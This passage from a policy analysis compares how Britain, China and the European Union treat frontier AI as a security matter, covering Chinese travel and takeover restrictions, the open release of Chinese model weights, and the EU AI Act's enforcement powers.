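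BAE Systems' *Why the UK needs its own 'Frontier' AI model* (2026) argues that a model built and hosted in Britain would remain available in the worst circumstances. The American restriction on Fable 5 soon became an example of the problem, and the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* presents Lumen Sovereign as part of the answer. But the restriction cannot have prompted the plan for Lumen Sovereign, which Tech.eu reported on 8 June, four days before the American directive.

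The plan is ordinary industrial policy with some defence customers. The companies will help define the model's uses and security requirements, but their involvement gives the Ministry of Defence no authority over civilian AI. Cosine's customers can also keep using foreign models. The plan would no longer be ordinary industrial policy if the government let a security agency choose Cosine's civilian customers as a condition of the public computing time, or if it required banks to use a British model on national security grounds.

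### Why security language is a weak signal in China

In 2014 Xi Jinping, China's leader, set out a "holistic" concept of national security that covered politics, the economy, culture, society, and science and technology as well as military defence. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security to include the state's political power, the people's welfare, and sustainable economic and social development. A Chinese official who calls AI a national security matter may therefore mean little more than that the state considers it important.

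The word *anquan* adds to the difficulty because it can refer to a reliable product or to the survival of the state. In the Chinese texts that Guo and Zhang studied, it was the only term that directly linked technical words such as "model" and "algorithm" to "society" and "governance". Counting uses of *anquan* would therefore suggest securitization almost everywhere. Officials use security language for so many subjects that it is weak evidence of securitization (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

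China's rules on releasing models are also hard to score. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content. Companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator. The regulator already controlled online platforms in similar ways, so the rules extend an old system of political control to a new product and give little indication that officials regard frontier AI as exceptionally dangerous. A similar American rule, run by a body that decides partly on national security grounds, would be strong evidence of securitization.

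A better approach is to look for restrictions that are new by Chinese standards, particularly on people, foreign deals and the models themselves.

**Travel.** In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained by American authorities. *The Information* then reported that some employees of the developer DeepSeek had given up their passports and could not travel freely. Neither report identified a published rule for AI researchers, but Chinese law allows the state to stop citizens from leaving if it thinks their departure could harm national security. State bodies have also long held the passports of many officials, so the significant change is that such limits now apply to a private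 company's engineers.

**Foreign deals.** The main case is Manus, which makes an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for its user). Its Chinese founders had moved the business to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry began examining whether the deal complied with export and foreign investment rules. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two founders from leaving China. In April the Chinese office that screens foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase.

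Governments often screen takeovers, and the legal power that China used has close equivalents elsewhere. Britain's National Security and Investment Act, for example, lets ministers block purchases of AI companies. China's use of its power against a company that had already moved abroad was less usual, as was the reported treatment of the founders. Together these events are perhaps three times as likely if China has securitized advanced AI as if it was doing ordinary investment screening. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that China wanted leverage, because it was also in a trade dispute with the United States. Manus also relied on other companies' models, so officials may have cared more about losing talented engineers than about any danger from a frontier model.

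**Export and open release.** Since 2020, China has required exporters to get a licence for some AI techniques, including the personalised recommendation methods that apps such as TikTok use. Yet Chinese developers were still publishing the weights of their leading models in 2026, including the two that the British institute tested. RUSI sees this as a diplomatic advantage for China, because countries that fear losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones.

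The open release of Chinese model weights is the best evidence against the view that China has securitized frontier models because of their capabilities. If the government considered the weights a grave danger, or a secret that gave it a decisive lead, it would probably have stopped their publication before worrying about a company like Manus. The claim that rivals may take China's talent and technology fits these measures much better than the claim that AI itself is the threat.

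### Public powers and sovereignty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission wide powers over commercial models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The office can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. It must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for each request, and set a deadline.

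The Commission can also require a developer under Article 93 to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

On paper, these powers reach at least as far into civilian AI as the American directive on Fable 5 did. They are still ordinary regulation, because a civilian body holds them under a published law, must give reasons and is answerable to a court. RUSI contrasts them with the classified American threshold for covered frontier models. The EU's main threshold is public. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

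A regulator with clear powers may still lack good access to the models. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Companies have cooperated with the British institute partly because it cannot punish them, but it has no remedy if they stop.

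The AI Act excludes systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's targeting system therefore falls outside the Act, but if the supplier also sells it for civilian use, the civilian version has to comply. This is close to the distinction between controlling defence uses and controlling the technology. It does not prove that European governments reject a security approach, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. France or Germany could impose its own security measure, which a search limited to EU institutions would miss.

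European leaders increasingly talk about technological sovereignty. In June 2026 the Commission announced a package that includes a strategy for open-source software and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to expand Europe's infrastructure for frontier AI. RUSI argues that Washington's preferential access to new models, followed by the sudden loss of Fable 5, strengthened the case for European alternatives.

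The perceived danger here is dependence on a foreign supplier whose government can cut off access. This differs from fear of a rival's AI, theft, AI itself or one unreliable company. The main response so far has been to spend money and propose laws that the European Parliament and the member states can amend or reject, so this is still ordinary politics.

### How the three compare

| | Named threat | Reach beyond defence use | Procedure bypassed | Lasts or spreads |
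|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Misuse of AI; loss of human control | Tests commercial models by agreement | None | Institute since 2023; new laws under discussion |
| China | Social disorder; loss of technology and talent to rivals | Public AI services, foreign takeovers and, reportedly, researchers' travel | Little by Chinese standards for services; no published rule for the reported travel advice | Service rules since 2023; travel and deal restrictions reported since 2025 |
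| European Union | Harm to health, safety and rights; dependence on foreign suppliers | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | None; courts can review fines | Permanent law, enforceable since August 2026 |

Alarm about AI is widespread, but few governments have transferred authority over it to security bodies. Britain has issued some of the strongest official warnings but has no compulsory power over releases. The EU has strong compulsory powers but gave them to a civilian regulator. China most resembles the United States, because both have used security powers against private AI companies without waiting for a new law. But they protected different things. The American directive restricted who could use a capable model, while China mainly tried to keep people and companies from leaving and let its developers give capable models away.

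Britain and the EU may also have had fewer opportunities to restrict frontier AI. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so European governments have less to restrict and depend more on others for access. Their restraint is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had many such companies and left them alone. The best test in Britain would be Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. A British order that required its researchers to get security clearance, or delayed one of its models on national security grounds, would show that the American measures of 2026 were part of a wider pattern.
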